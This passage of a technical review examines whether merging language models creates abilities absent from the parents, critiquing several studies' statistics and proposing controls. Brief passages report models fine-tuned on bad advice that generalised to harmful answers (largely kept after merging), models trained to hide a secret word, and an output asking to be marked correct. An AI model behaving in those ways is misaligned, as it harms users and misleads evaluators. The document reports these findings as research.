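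Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to tests that the search had not used, as they should if the skill is general. A model tuned on GSM8K scored 13.30 on MATH, a model tuned on DROP scored 38.70 on BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks), and a model tuned on MMLU scored 27.17 on MMLU-Pro. Each scored higher than four rival methods tuned in the same way, but they led the runner-up by seven, three and one questions in a thousand, respectively.

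The results are weaker when compared with the parents' scores. The 13.30 on MATH is below the best expert's 14.30, and the 27.17 on MMLU-Pro is only six questions above the best expert's 26.57. On BBH, the gain over the best expert's listed score of 30.22 would be large, but that score and two other BBH baseline scores are identical to those for a multilingual mathematics test in the same table, which looks like a copying error. The transfer tests therefore give little reason to think that the method produced a reasoning skill its parents lacked.

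### One question about a company's investments

Individual questions can illustrate a new combination of skills. In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) merged three versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had pretrained further, one each on finance, mathematics and Japanese. They first merged each version with the base model, which recovers general skills, and then merged the resulting finance and mathematics models.

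The combined model averaged 38.9 over 18 financial tasks, compared with 35.9 for the finance parent and 23.9 for the mathematics parent. Its lead over whichever parent did better on a given task averaged 2.0 points, or 2.1 for a version merged with TIES. Adding the Japanese model lowered the average score to 37.8, or to 31.6 with TIES.

Ueda and colleagues tried nine settings for every merge and kept the one that scored best on these same tasks, so the selection effect probably accounts for part of the two points. Their strictest baseline is a hypothetical oracle that uses the better parent for each task, and the merged model's total score was 5% higher. The pooled parent score is a harder standard than the oracle because it also includes questions that only the weaker parent on a task solved. None of the study's six measures counts questions that the merged model solved and both parents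 failed.

The evidence for a new skill is a single worked example from the task where merging helped most. The models had to work out how much a company's income from "non-marketable equity and other investments" would have changed between 2017 and 2018 if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The accompanying table gives −$46 million for 2017, so the answer is 20 − (−46) = 66. The finance model took a figure of 42 from the wrong row and answered 5. The mathematics model calculated with numbers that aren't in the table. The merged model found the −46 and answered 66.

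Ueda and colleagues call this a genuine emerging ability that combines the finance model's reading of documents with the mathematics model's arithmetic. It could be, but the subtraction is easy, and the finance model failed because it used the wrong row. The mathematics model's answer turned into a request to mark it as correct and then an unrelated exercise about borrowing, which looks more like incoherent output than a missing skill. The case doesn't show that either model would have failed again on a second attempt. Even the merged model's solution is a little muddled, since it first describes the −46 as the change between 2016 and 2017.

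The next question in the set had the opposite result. It asks for the percentage change in revenue from $1,114 million if the following year's revenue had been $2,000 million. The mathematics model correctly answered 79.5%, while the combined model invented an adjustment to the first year's revenue and answered 0.81%. Treating the first case as a skill created by merging would require treating this one as a skill destroyed by it. It's at least as plausible that several of these models can answer both questions, but not on every attempt.

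### Asking the parents again

The obvious way to test that suspicion is to give each parent more than one attempt. Language models can choose each word partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. Researchers use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

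pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A parent with a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt will usually fail it once, but has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) used this method to examine reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but with many attempts the base models solved more problems. The training had mostly made the models more reliable at problems that the base models could already sometimes solve, and a merge could easily do the same.

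Without this control, chance alone can produce a high new-solve rate. Suppose three parents each have a 30% chance of solving any question on a test. All three will fail about 34% of the questions on their first attempt. A fourth model with the same ability will solve 30% of those, which gives a new-solve rate of 30%.

This is a serious problem for *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a broad comparison that shares its first author with the swarm study. The researchers tested many ways of making models work together, including merging, debating and passing questions to whichever model seems best suited. On average, these methods solved 18.5% of the problems that none of three starting models had solved, which the researchers call "collaborative emergence". The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so every answer involved some randomness.

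On coding, the swarm search solved 28.6% of the problems that every starting model had failed, and a method that involves further training solved 38.1%. The test had 114 problems and the best starting model solved 63, so at most 51 could have been failed by every model. Only totals of 21 and 42 fit both percentages, which means the swarm search solved either six or 12 new problems. The comparison already includes a system that could serve as a good control, because it only passes each question to one of the starting models and so can't have a new skill. Its rate would show how often a fresh attempt alone solves a problem that the starting models had failed.

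*Heterogeneous Swarms* (2025) reports a similar figure, 18.1%, for systems in which several models pass text to one another. The study uses the share of starting models that solved a group of questions as the system's expected accuracy on that group. For questions that none of them solved, the expected accuracy is zero, so every lucky guess counts as a gain.

Dai and colleagues made the comparison properly, or nearly so. They chose sets of three or eight evolved merges and measured their coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the set answers correctly. The control was the general-purpose parent, which made three or eight attempts at a temperature of 0.7. They also rewrote the multiple-choice tests as open questions, because a set of models can cover every multiple-choice question if, between them, they pick each option once. Another language model judged the answers.

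With eight attempts on each side, the merges covered 1.0 point less than the control for Qwen2, 0.6 points more for Qwen2.5, 1.5 more for Qwen3 and 7.0 more for DeepSeek. The average lead of 2.0 points therefore comes mostly from DeepSeek. For the other three families, a set of different merges covered about as much as repeated attempts by one parent.

The parents' existing skills can explain at least part of even the DeepSeek result. With three attempts on each side, the merges beat the control, a general chat model, by an average of 9.4 points over eight tests. Over four fifths of that lead came from competition mathematics and two coding tests, and the chat model is weak at both subjects. The three DeepSeek parents, which include a mathematics and a coding specialist, together solved 49.5% of the competition mathematics questions with one attempt each, almost exactly the same as the merges.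 On the coding tests they solved 71.3% and 63.0%, against 72.6% and 68.0% for the merges. A fair control has to divide the attempts among all the parents, a design that Dai and colleagues also describe. On GSM8K, however, the merges solved 84.0%, against 74.2% for the chat model and 55.0% for the three parents, so the specialists' skills don't explain the whole lead.

Dai and colleagues present a question from GPQA, a set of expert science questions, that their merged model solved and its parents failed. The merged model succeeded partly because its answer was short. The test cut off answers after 1,024 tokens, and most of the other models' answers were longer than that. The evolutionary search had used a limit of 512 tokens, so it favoured merges that gave short answers. Resampling the parents would not have revealed this, because more answers of the same length would still fail. A higher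 limit or an instruction to be concise might let the parents succeed.

On ordinary multiple-choice tests, giving parents more attempts doesn't help show whether they have a skill, because 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. A parent that solves a question once in a thousand attempts is also no use to someone who needs an answer today. Studies should therefore report how often each parent solves a question, as well as whether it ever does. A merge that raises the success rate from 5% to 80% is valuable even though it hasn't created a new ability.

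### Answers that flip for no good reason

In the swarm study, Feng and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give essentially the same answer every time. Chance still affects which answer it gives, because when two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change to the model's weights can switch it from one to the other.

*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) compares models with compressed copies of themselves. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely, so it should not give the model new skills. The copies often had nearly the same accuracy as the originals, but many individual answers had changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A test using only questions the original had failed would therefore make the copy appear to have gained skills.

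Merging changes the weights far more than careful compression does, so it should cause at least as many answers to flip by accident between right and wrong. A study of new solves therefore needs a second control, made by slightly compressing copies of each parent or adding a little random noise to them, without using any score as a guide. The new-solve rate of these copies shows how many failed questions become solvable when nothing useful has changed. The study also needs to count new failures. If a merge newly solves 40 questions but fails 40 that its parents could all answer reliably, the new solves look much more like reshuffled answers than a new skill.

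An invented example shows how the two controls work together. Suppose two parents each make one attempt at 1,000 questions with free-form answers, and both fail the same 400. Their merge solves 60 of the 400, so its new-solve rate is 15%. The researchers then give each parent 50 attempts at each of the 400 questions. At least one parent solves 130 of them, including 42 of the 60 that the merge solved. Neither parent solves the other 270, of which the merge solved 18, or 6.7%.

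Next, the researchers test slightly altered copies of the parents on the same 270 questions, with one attempt each. The copies solve five on average, or 1.9%, while the merge solves 18. The merge's advantage over meaningless changes is therefore about 13 questions, or 4.8%. This is less than a third of the original rate, but it is far too large to be an accident. The next step would be to try to elicit the ability from the parents with worked examples or a little training on similar problems.

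## Whether weight arithmetic can build an ability absent from every parent

Suppose a merged model consistently solves a kind of problem that its parents can't solve even with repeated attempts, worked examples and a little training. A plain merge involves no training, so the new ability would have to come from the arithmetic itself. Averaging weights can produce an ability that no parent has because a network's output is not proportional to its weights, and an example with just two weights is enough to show how.

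### Two parents that always output zero

Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another:

f(x) = w₁ × w₂ × x

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights. One parent has the weights (2, 0) and the other has (0, 2), so both output zero for every input. Their average is (1, 1), which outputs x. No input could get either parent to copy x this way, so the merged model has a new ability by even the strictest standard.

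Unequal mixtures work less well. If the second parent's share is λ, the merged model has weights (2(1 − λ), 2λ) and outputs 4λ(1 − λ)x, which rises from zero at λ = 0 to x at λ = 1/2 and falls back to zero at λ = 1. Averaging the parents' outputs instead of their weights would give zero for every λ.

Real networks have the same structure on a much larger scale. A signal passes through one layer of weights after another, so weights in different layers multiply each other. In the example, one parent has a working first layer and a dead second layer, the other has the reverse, and the merge takes the working layer from each.

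Whether the ability is new still depends on the base model. If the base was (0, 0), it also outputs zero, and the merge has gained an ability. If the base was (1, 1), it already had the ability, and fine-tuning removed it by changing the weights by (1, −1) in one parent and (−1, 1) in the other. Averaging the parents cancels those changes and restores the base. The parents and the merge are identical in both cases, so only a test of the base model can show whether merging created the ability or recovered it.

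### Why this may rarely happen in large models

Multiplication can destroy an ability just as easily. The parents (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output x, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs 0. A large model's abilities depend on many weights working together, so an unplanned interaction between two parents' weights seems much more likely to damage an ability than to produce a method for solving equations.

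Fine-tuned models also tend to stay close to their base, which keeps such interactions small. Suppose the base weights are (1, 1), and one parent adds 0.01 to the first weight while the other adds 0.01 to the second. Each parent's output is 1% higher than the base's. With both changes, the output is 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 times the input, a rise of 2.01%. Only 0.01 of those 2.01 percentage points comes from the interaction, and the rest is the sum of the parents' separate effects.

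There is some evidence that real networks behave this way. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that networks fine-tuned from a common starting point act approximately as linear maps, so the internal signals of an averaged network are close to the average of its parents' signals. Its experiments include small image classifiers, which differ greatly from a language model with billions of weights. Ilharco and colleagues point out that where the linearity is exact, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs.

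Averaging two parents' outputs can produce the right answer to a question that both parents get wrong. Suppose the correct option is C. One parent gives A a probability of 45%, B 15% and C 40%, so it answers A. The other gives A 15%, B 45% and C 40%, so it answers B. The averages are 30%, 30% and 40%, so the merge answers C. It has computed nothing new, since C was already both parents' second choice. A newly solved question is therefore weak evidence that the parents' weights have interacted to produce an ability.

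The argument in principle can't settle what happens in large models. An experiment needs an ability that the parents mostly lack and some proof that a model of the same kind can learn it from the same data.

### Finding another model's secret word

Zhou and Rodolà (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They looked at a superadditive ability, one that is weak in each separately trained model but strong in a model trained on all their data together. If the jointly trained model has the ability and the merged model doesn't, neither the data nor the size of the network can explain the failure. Other studies lack this comparison, so they can't rule out those explanations.

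Their models were activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The oracle's prompt contains placeholders followed by a question, such as whether a sentence is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers take one of the other model's activations, scale it to the size of the oracle's own internal signal, and add it to that signal. The oracle then answers in words.

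An oracle can gain abilities it wasn't trained for. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 versions of Google's Gemma, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Their best oracle had not been trained on this task or on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

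Zhou and Rodolà took two parents from this family of oracles. One had learned to answer yes-or-no questions that classify a text from its activations, and the other to answer questions about the instructions a model had been given, such as what tone to use. A third oracle had trained on both tasks. None of the three was trained to find secret words.

On prompts where the base model did not already reveal the word, neither parent found it more than 9.5% of the time, while the jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time. Zhou and Rodolà tried weighted sums of the parents in various proportions, TIES, and two merges built to resemble the oracle as closely as possible. All scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

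The two parents together solved at most 19.0% of the prompts, so the jointly trained oracle must have solved at least 4.7% of the prompts that both parents failed. No merge comes near 19.0%, so the totals don't prove that any merge solved a prompt both parents failed.

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging "cannot create" a superadditive ability, which is a little stronger than their results support. The best merge, a simple equal-weight one, scored 3.1 points above the better parent, closing about a fifth of the gap between that parent and the joint oracle. The same merge reached 84% of the joint oracle's above-chance performance at classification, but only 53% of its success with secret words.

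Part of the joint oracle's advantage over the parents may come from seeing more examples. Karvonen and colleagues found that a more varied mixture usually helped when the number of examples was held at 400,000, and that increasing the number to a million helped further. These effects could explain why each parent was weak on its own. They do not explain the merge's weakness well, because its parents had between them been trained on both of the joint oracle's tasks.

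### How much of the joint model the parents can rebuild

Zhou and Rodolà explain the failure with geometry. Write C for the classification parent's change to the base model's weights, Q for the other parent's change, and J for the joint oracle's change. A weighted merge changes the base by

αC + βQ

and the only freedom is in choosing α and β. However many weights the model has, every such merge lies on one flat plane.

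In a toy model with three weights, let C be (1, 0, 0), Q be (0, 1, 0) and J be (1, 1, 2). The closest merge to J is its projection onto the plane of C and Q, (1, 1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). J has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the projection has a squared length of 2, so merging the parents can recover a third of J's squared length. No values of α and β do better, because neither parent changed the third weight.

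For the real oracles, combining the parents' changes could reproduce 37% of the joint change in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate values of α and β for each part of the network raised this only to 40% and 33%. The two parents' changes were almost perpendicular, so they were not cancelling each other out, and there was little conflict for recipes such as TIES to reduce.

The remainder was necessary but useless alone. When it was added to the base model without the projection, the model found none of the secret words. Zhou and Rodolà then started from the projection in Qwen3-8B, which scored only 9.7%, and gradually added the remainder back. The score rose almost in a straight line to the joint oracle's 23.7%. The projection plus the whole remainder is the joint oracle by definition, so the endpoint was guaranteed, but the steady climb suggests that the missing ability is spread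 through the remainder and does not switch on at some threshold.

The 37% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the two-weight network, (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) all output x. A merge could therefore find secret words without closely matching this joint oracle's weights. A second joint oracle, trained on the same data from a different random start, would be a useful control. If its change could rebuild only half of the first one's, much of the parents' shortfall would come from ordinary differences between training runs. The classification scores support this caution, since a merge can keep most of the classification skill while missing well over half of the joint change.

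The low scores of the merges are better evidence. One α and one β for the whole network allow so few combinations that a sweep should come close to the best one. But when Zhou and Rodolà used separate settings for every part of the network, they chose them to match the joint oracle's weights and did not search for the settings that found the most secret words. A search greatly improved the Japanese mathematics merge, so it might also raise the merged oracles' score above 12.6%, though the score would have to nearly double to match joint training.

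MERGEvolve's random noise can take a model off the plane, but only by adding a form of training.

In the same study, models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice had also begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Merging two such models kept 83% to 96% of this broader harmful behaviour. When one was merged with a harmless model instead, the broader behaviour usually faded faster than the bad advice.

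All of these experiments merged LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights. Merging complete models also combines parts that adapters don't change, such as the output layer, and Zhou and Rodolà leave that case to future work. They also tested only one superadditive ability, involving secret words, which may be unusually hard or easy to obtain by merging.

### Word problems solved with code

The main evidence on the other side is *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reports a merge that beat both its parents and a jointly trained model. The test was GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 problems like those in GSM8K but with larger numbers. In one problem, a woman cuts each of five pies into 425,558 pieces, and the model must work out how many the guests took if 14 are left. A model can set up the calculation correctly and still get the multiplication wrong, so Prabhakar and colleagues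 asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran.

They trained one adapter for Llama 7B on mathematics problems and another on general coding tasks. They then merged the adapters using two numbers per layer, one for each adapter, learned from a small sample of the two training sets. Like the six numbers in Akiba and colleagues' search, these are too few to encode much mathematics.

| Model | GSM-Hard (%) |
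|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 5.91 |
| With the coding adapter | 8.04 |
| With the mathematics adapter | 14.18 |
| Trained on both datasets together | 18.8 |
| Merge of the two adapters | 21.11 |

The coding adapter adds 2.1 points to the base model's score and the mathematics adapter adds 8.3, but the merge adds 15.2. Prabhakar and colleagues call this a super-linear improvement. They argue that the two parents together can solve at most about 16% of the problems, so the merge must solve at least 5% that neither parent can.

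That calculation assumes that each parent still solves every problem the base model could, which the researchers call a reasonable assumption in a footnote. But fine-tuned models often fail some problems that their base model solved. Without the assumption, the parents together could solve as much as 8.04 + 14.18 = 22.22% of the problems, more than the merge solves, so the totals don't show that the merge solves any problem that both parents fail.

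The merge very likely still solved some problems that neither parent solved. The parents solve about 106 and 187 problems, and the merge solves about 278. The parents could have covered all 278 only if they shared at most 15 successes. That is about the overlap expected if their successes were unrelated, and related models usually overlap more. So the merge probably solved a fair number of problems that both parents failed, though perhaps fewer than the 63 or so that the assumption implies.

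The merge's success looks like two existing skills working together. The mathematics parent scores 55% on the original GSM8K, so it can apparently reason through many problems of this kind when the numbers are small. It lacks reliable arithmetic, which writing a program supplies. The merge's 21.11% is well within the limit set by the parent's 55%. Crisostomi describes merges of language models with mathematics models as creating new skills "by composing existing ones", which also fits this case.

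The comparison with joint training is less clear. The merge leads by 2.3 points (about 30 problems), or around one and a half standard errors. The jointly trained model made frequent coding errors and sometimes failed to write a program, while the merges produced a program more than 99% of the time. Some of the lead may therefore come from output format. In a later experiment with three adapters trained on different wordings of one task, every merge did worse than joint training.

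This result would contradict a general rule that merging can't match joint training, but not what Zhou and Rodolà found about secret words. A GSM-Hard problem divides neatly into setting up the calculation and writing it as code, and each parent had practised one of those steps. Nobody knows a similar way to divide the search for a secret word between the two oracles' tasks.

*LoRA Soups* also bears on the two-weight example, because an adapter is itself a product. It stores its change to a layer as two thin matrices, B and A, that the network multiplies together. A merge can add the finished products, as the successful method did, or it can add the factors first:

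(α₁B₁ + α₂B₂)(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂) = α₁²B₁A₁ + α₂²B₂A₂ + α₁α₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last bracket combines one factor from each parent. If B₁ = 2, A₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and A₂ = 2, this is the earlier example, and the only useful part of the merge comes from that bracket. These cross-terms can take a merge outside the plane that Zhou and Rodolà describe. But the versions of TIES and DARE that Prabhakar and colleagues applied to the factors did worse than joint training. This is only a rough test, because those methods also delete some of the parents' weights, but it gives no sign that the cross-terms were useful.

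### Two facts learned by different adapters

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are much more doubtful about combining adapters. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live, using false facts that the base model could not already know. The combined model had to say where a person's spouse lives, which requires a fact from each adapter.

Summing two adapters that had each learned one fact almost always failed to produce a model that could answer questions requiring both. With real names and places, six models of 3 to 70 billion weights scored between 1% and 8.8%, even when prompted to reason step by step. In Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation, an adapter that has learned a fact responds to prompts like the one it was trained on. A question about the home of someone's spouse partly resembles both kinds of training prompt,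 so the sum of the adapters produces a blend of two answers and never uses the first to look up the second.

The proof assumes a single-layer network and adapts only its final weights. The output is therefore linear in the adapted weights, without the multiplication between layers that lets the two-weight network succeed. The experiments are better evidence here because they used full-sized models.

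In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues gave both adapters some extra training on invented people, including worked examples that first name the spouse and then say where the spouse lives. Accuracy on the original questions rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%. When the extra examples gave only the final answer, accuracy stayed between 1% and 11.8%. Examples that chained other pairs of relations, such as where someone's spouse studied or where someone's parent lives, raised accuracy to between 43.1% and 92.2%.

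In the successful runs, neither adapter could have answered the questions properly alone, because each had seen only half of the facts, and no prompt would have supplied the other half. This is a very clear case of a combination doing what no parent can. But both parents had already learned to chain two facts, so the combination only had to bring the facts together. The successes also came from Arrow, a technique that adjusts how much each adapter is used according to the text being processed. A fixed merge is less flexible and might do worse.

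These results are consistent with Zhou and Rodolà's. The combined model succeeded when the parents already had the pieces and a way to connect them, and mostly failed when it had to find the connection itself.

Chen and colleagues object that GSM-Hard was too easy a test of combination because it changes only the numbers in familiar problems, not their structure. They trained separate adapters on ordinary problems and on problems with one extra clause, then tested the combination on problems with two extra clauses. Averaging the adapters raised a small general model's score from 5% to 10%, but lowered the scores of two specialised mathematics models from 47% to 24% and from 68% to 34%. The fall was probably due more to the training examples than to merging, because the specialised models normally use code to solve problems and the adapters had been trained on solutions written only in words.

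### Spherical merges

SLERP follows a curve between its parents' weights, but for fine-tuned versions of one base model, the result is nearly the same as a weighted average. At the halfway point, SLERP multiplies each parent's weights by 1/(2 cos(θ/2)), where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If that angle is 5 degrees, the two multipliers add up to 1.001, compared with 1 for a plain average.

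Lu, Luu and Buehler nevertheless reported in 2024 that SLERP merges had abilities beyond those of their parents. They adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to materials science and found that merging could raise scores on questions from the field above those of both parents. A model with 1.7 billion weights showed no such benefit, and they suggested that merging may only work above a certain scale. One small model is weak evidence for a threshold, since it also differed from the larger ones in its design and original training. Scale also can't explain why Zhou and Rodolà's result was different, because Qwen3-8B is as large as the models that benefited.

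The materials-science merges could have scored higher because they combined one parent's technical knowledge with the other's better ability to follow instructions, or because merging restored general skills that specialised training had weakened. Zhou and Rodolà compared merges with a model known to have learned a superadditive ability, but the materials-science study had no such comparison.

Medical models show a similar pattern. *BioMistral* (2024) reports equal merges of Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model, with a version of Mistral trained further on medical text. SLERP worked best, scoring on average 5.11% higher than the medical parent. In a second comparison, after fine-tuning on the tasks, the best merge beat the medical parent by 2.06% and the general one by 3.48%. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) examines merges of general models with mathematics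 or coding models. Most scored between their parents, but SLERP beat both parents on more subtasks than other recipes did. The medical merges' gains of a few points are about what one would expect from combining medical knowledge with a better ability to follow the question.

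## How often merges beat their best parent when nobody picks the winners

Researchers and hobbyists mostly publish merges that work. Twenty published merges that beat their parents could have come from 25 attempts or from 25,000, and their scores wouldn't show which. Song and Zheng may be right that well-chosen combinations can exceed the capabilities of individual models, but the top Open LLM Leaderboard places they point to can't show how many attempts failed, because hobbyists chose which merges to submit. This selection also makes the published gains larger than those of a typical merge.

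The rate also depends on which models a merge has to beat. A merge can beat the base model and still lose to one of its parents. Lee and colleagues' repaired mathematics and coding merge did the reverse, beating every parent but losing to the base.

### Random draws from twelve fine-tuned models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, chose the parents at random. They took two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with three to eight billion weights, and collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each from Hugging Face. These versions had varied purposes. The Llama ones included models for Italian, for finance and for judging offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. For each base model, they drew 15 random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten parents, merged each set with fixed settings, and also merged all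 twelve. They averaged each model's accuracy over 16 standard tests.

Only a quarter of the fine-tuned models scored higher than their own base, and the fine-tuned models as a group averaged 1.1 points lower. The table shows how the merges compared with the base, averaged over the four base models. "Plain average" is what Hitit and colleagues call Task Arithmetic, which averages the parents' weights under their settings. Iso-C is a newer method that splits the combined change into separate directions and gives them all equal strength.

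| Parents merged | Plain average: beat the base (%) | Mean difference (points) | TIES: beat the base (%) | Mean difference (points) | Iso-C: beat the base (%) | Mean difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | −0.02 | 78 | +0.11 | 33 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 88 | +0.50 | 85 | +0.14 | 30 | −1.23 |
| 6 | 100 | +0.74 | 87 | +0.18 | 12 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 100 | +0.87 | 85 | +0.17 | 10 | −2.70 |
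| 10 | 100 | +0.93 | 80 | +0.17 | 0 | −3.73 |
| 12 | 100 | +1.02 | 75 | +0.13 | 0 | −5.36 |

With two parents, plain averaging beats the base about half the time. With six or more, it always did, but Hitit and colleagues describe the gains as generally less than 1%. Only merges of the larger Llama model gained clearly more, with a peak of 1.62 points. The 100% success rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the merges share most of their parents. Any two sets of ten drawn from the same twelve models have at least eight in common, so the 15 merges of ten parents are nearly the same merge repeated.

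The gains probably don't come from adding up the parents' special skills. Hitit and colleagues found that most of the parents' task vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other. Averaging twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector 1/√12, or 29%, as long as each one, with each parent's change at a twelfth of its full strength. That seems too little to carry over much of what a specialist learned. But averaging would preserve a small improvement that many of the parents share, and would partly cancel the different kinds of damage done by fine-tuning.

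The results for TIES depend heavily on the multiplier applied to its combined change. In the first version of the study, in 2025, Hitit and colleagues reported that TIES beat the base model for only 31% of pairs. None of the merges of all twelve beat it, and they scored 4.3 points below it on average. For the revised version, they set the multiplier to 0.1, and the large losses disappeared. But 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, and the average gain never reached 0.2 points. TIES avoided harm mainly by leaving the base model almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that TIES is sensitive to the multiplier because the changes it keeps add up, while a plain average would let them cancel.

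### The comparison with the best parent

Hitit and colleagues also compared the plain averages with the best fine-tuned model for each base. By their count, merges of four or more parents beat that model at least 80% of the time for three of the base models, but never for the larger Llama. They conclude that merging often outperforms the best available fine-tuned model.

However, the reference models in this comparison were meant to be the best fine-tuned models, and they can't have been. For Qwen3-4B, 75% of the fine-tuned models scored higher than the reference model. For the other three base models, between 17% and 67% did. Both Qwen3 reference models even scored below their own base models, although three fine-tuned versions of the 4B base and four of the 8B base scored above theirs.

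The true lead over the best parent must therefore be smaller than the published one. The merge of all twelve Qwen3-4B versions beat the base by 0.88 points. At least one parent also beat the base, so the merge's lead over its best parent is less than 0.88 points and may be negative. By the same reasoning, the lead is less than 0.74 points for Qwen3-8B, where the published lead is 1.49, and less than 0.82 for the smaller Llama. The merge of all twelve versions of the larger Llama scored at least 0.58 points below its best parent.

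The comparison also works against smaller merges. Hitit and colleagues compared every merge with the same reference model, but a random pair drawn from the twelve models includes that one only a sixth of the time. Many of the merges that "lost to the best model" therefore lost to a model that was not their parent.

The counts give a rough minimum for how often a merge beats all its parents. A merge that beats the base when none of its parents does must also beat every parent. Given how many of the fine-tuned models beat their base, about 16 of the 60 random sets of four should contain no model that does. Only seven of the 60 merges failed to beat the base. Even if all seven came from those 16 sets, about nine merges (15% of the total) would have beaten every parent. The real share could be much higher, but the published figures aren't enough to determine it.

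Merges of randomly chosen models sometimes beat all their parents, even when nobody selects the winners. But these wins are in average accuracy, and the merge may just have avoided the damage that fine-tuning did to each parent.

### What a random draw can miss

Someone who thinks merging creates skills could object that these are the wrong parents. The Japanese mathematics model came from parents that each had something the others lacked, and random sets of public models will rarely complement each other so well. The versions of the larger Llama include Swallow, a Japanese model, and a model trained on PRM800K, a collection of graded solutions to mathematics problems. Twelve models form 66 possible pairs, so 15 different random pairs would include the pairing of these two less than a quarter of the time.

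Even if it had been drawn, the tests could hardly have shown a combined skill. None is in Japanese and all are multiple choice, so a merge that had learned to write out mathematical solutions in Japanese would get no credit for it. Hitit and colleagues also ran the models without the chat format that many of them were trained to use, which may have lowered some parents' scores more than others.

An average over 16 tests can hide a large gain on one of them. When the researchers merged all twelve versions of the smaller Llama with Iso-C, the merged model improved by 13% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, although its average fell by 2.5 points. This was the largest gain on any test in the study, so luck may account for part of it. A PROST score also doesn't show whether the parents could have solved the same questions.

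Using fixed settings also affects the success rate, since the recipe behind the Japanese mathematics model gave a clear gain only after a search over settings. Merging random parents with fixed settings shows how often casual merging succeeds. Someone who chose the parents carefully and tuned the merge should do better.

In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues did choose parents with distinct skills. For each Qwen3 base, they merged three mathematics models, then three medical models, then all six together. For the 8B model, the merge of all six did almost as well on each subject as the merge of that subject's three specialists. The simpler merging methods gave similar results for the 4B model. This shows that one model can have both skills with little loss. But the researchers tested mathematics and medicine separately, so they could not have detected an ability to solve medical problems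 that need mathematics.

### Five specialists in one model

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained its own specialist models, which removes the uncertainty about what each parent had learned. The researchers started from eight base models, the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 and two Gemma 2 models. They trained five specialists from each, in mathematics, coding, following instructions, languages other than English, and safety. They merged each set of five with eight methods, one of them in two versions, which gave 72 merges. They tuned the settings on separate tasks and published a score for every merge.

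Their score is the share of the specialists' performance that the merge keeps:

score = average over the five domains of (merge's result ÷ specialist's result)

The best method, Localize-and-Stitch, kept 89.7% on average, and the weakest kept 83.0%. Localize-and-Stitch finds the small set of weights that matter most for each specialist and copies only the changes to those weights into the base. Merging worked much better with larger or instruction-tuned models. The best merge of the ordinary three-billion-weight Llama kept 80.7%, and the best merge of the eight-billion-weight version kept 91.7%. He and colleagues note that an earlier study of Google's PaLM-2 models, with up to 64 billion weights, also found that stronger base models merge better.

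Only five of the 72 merges scored above 100%, with a high of 106.5%, and all five came from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with nine billion weights. An average above 100% means the merge beat the specialist in at least one domain, but possibly only one. For example, a merge that scored 95% in four domains and 150% in the fifth would average 106%. A score of 150% could occur if the fifth specialist were weak, perhaps because fine-tuning had harmed a skill the base model already had. A merge that averages 90% may also beat a specialist in one domain.

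He and colleagues report that a model trained on all the domains' data together generally did better in those domains than the merges did, particularly when the tasks didn't conflict and the data were well balanced. Zhou and Rodolà also found that joint training did better than merging for secret words. These results suggest that the merges' small leads over joint training in some of the Swahili and GSM-Hard experiments are not typical.

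Outside the five domains, the merges had an advantage over joint training because they kept more of the base model's general knowledge. He and colleagues measured this with six tests they had not trained any of the specialists for, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, medical research questions and translation from French. The merging methods kept only between 85.7% and 91.7% of the base's performance on average. Ten of the 72 merges beat the base, none by more than 2.7%, and nine of those ten came from the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma. If merging often produced skills beyond the parents' training, some of these scores should have risen well above the base's.

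These losses seem to conflict with Hitit and colleagues' result that averaging six or more models always beat the base. Plain averaging of He and colleagues' five specialists kept 91.0% of the base's performance on the outside tests. The two studies also share some parents, since five of the twelve versions of the smaller Llama that Hitit and colleagues used are MergeBench specialists. The difference may come from the tests. Translation and most of the reading tests require a model to write its answer, and merging could harm writing more than choosing between options. Averaging five models also dilutes each one's changes less than averaging twelve.

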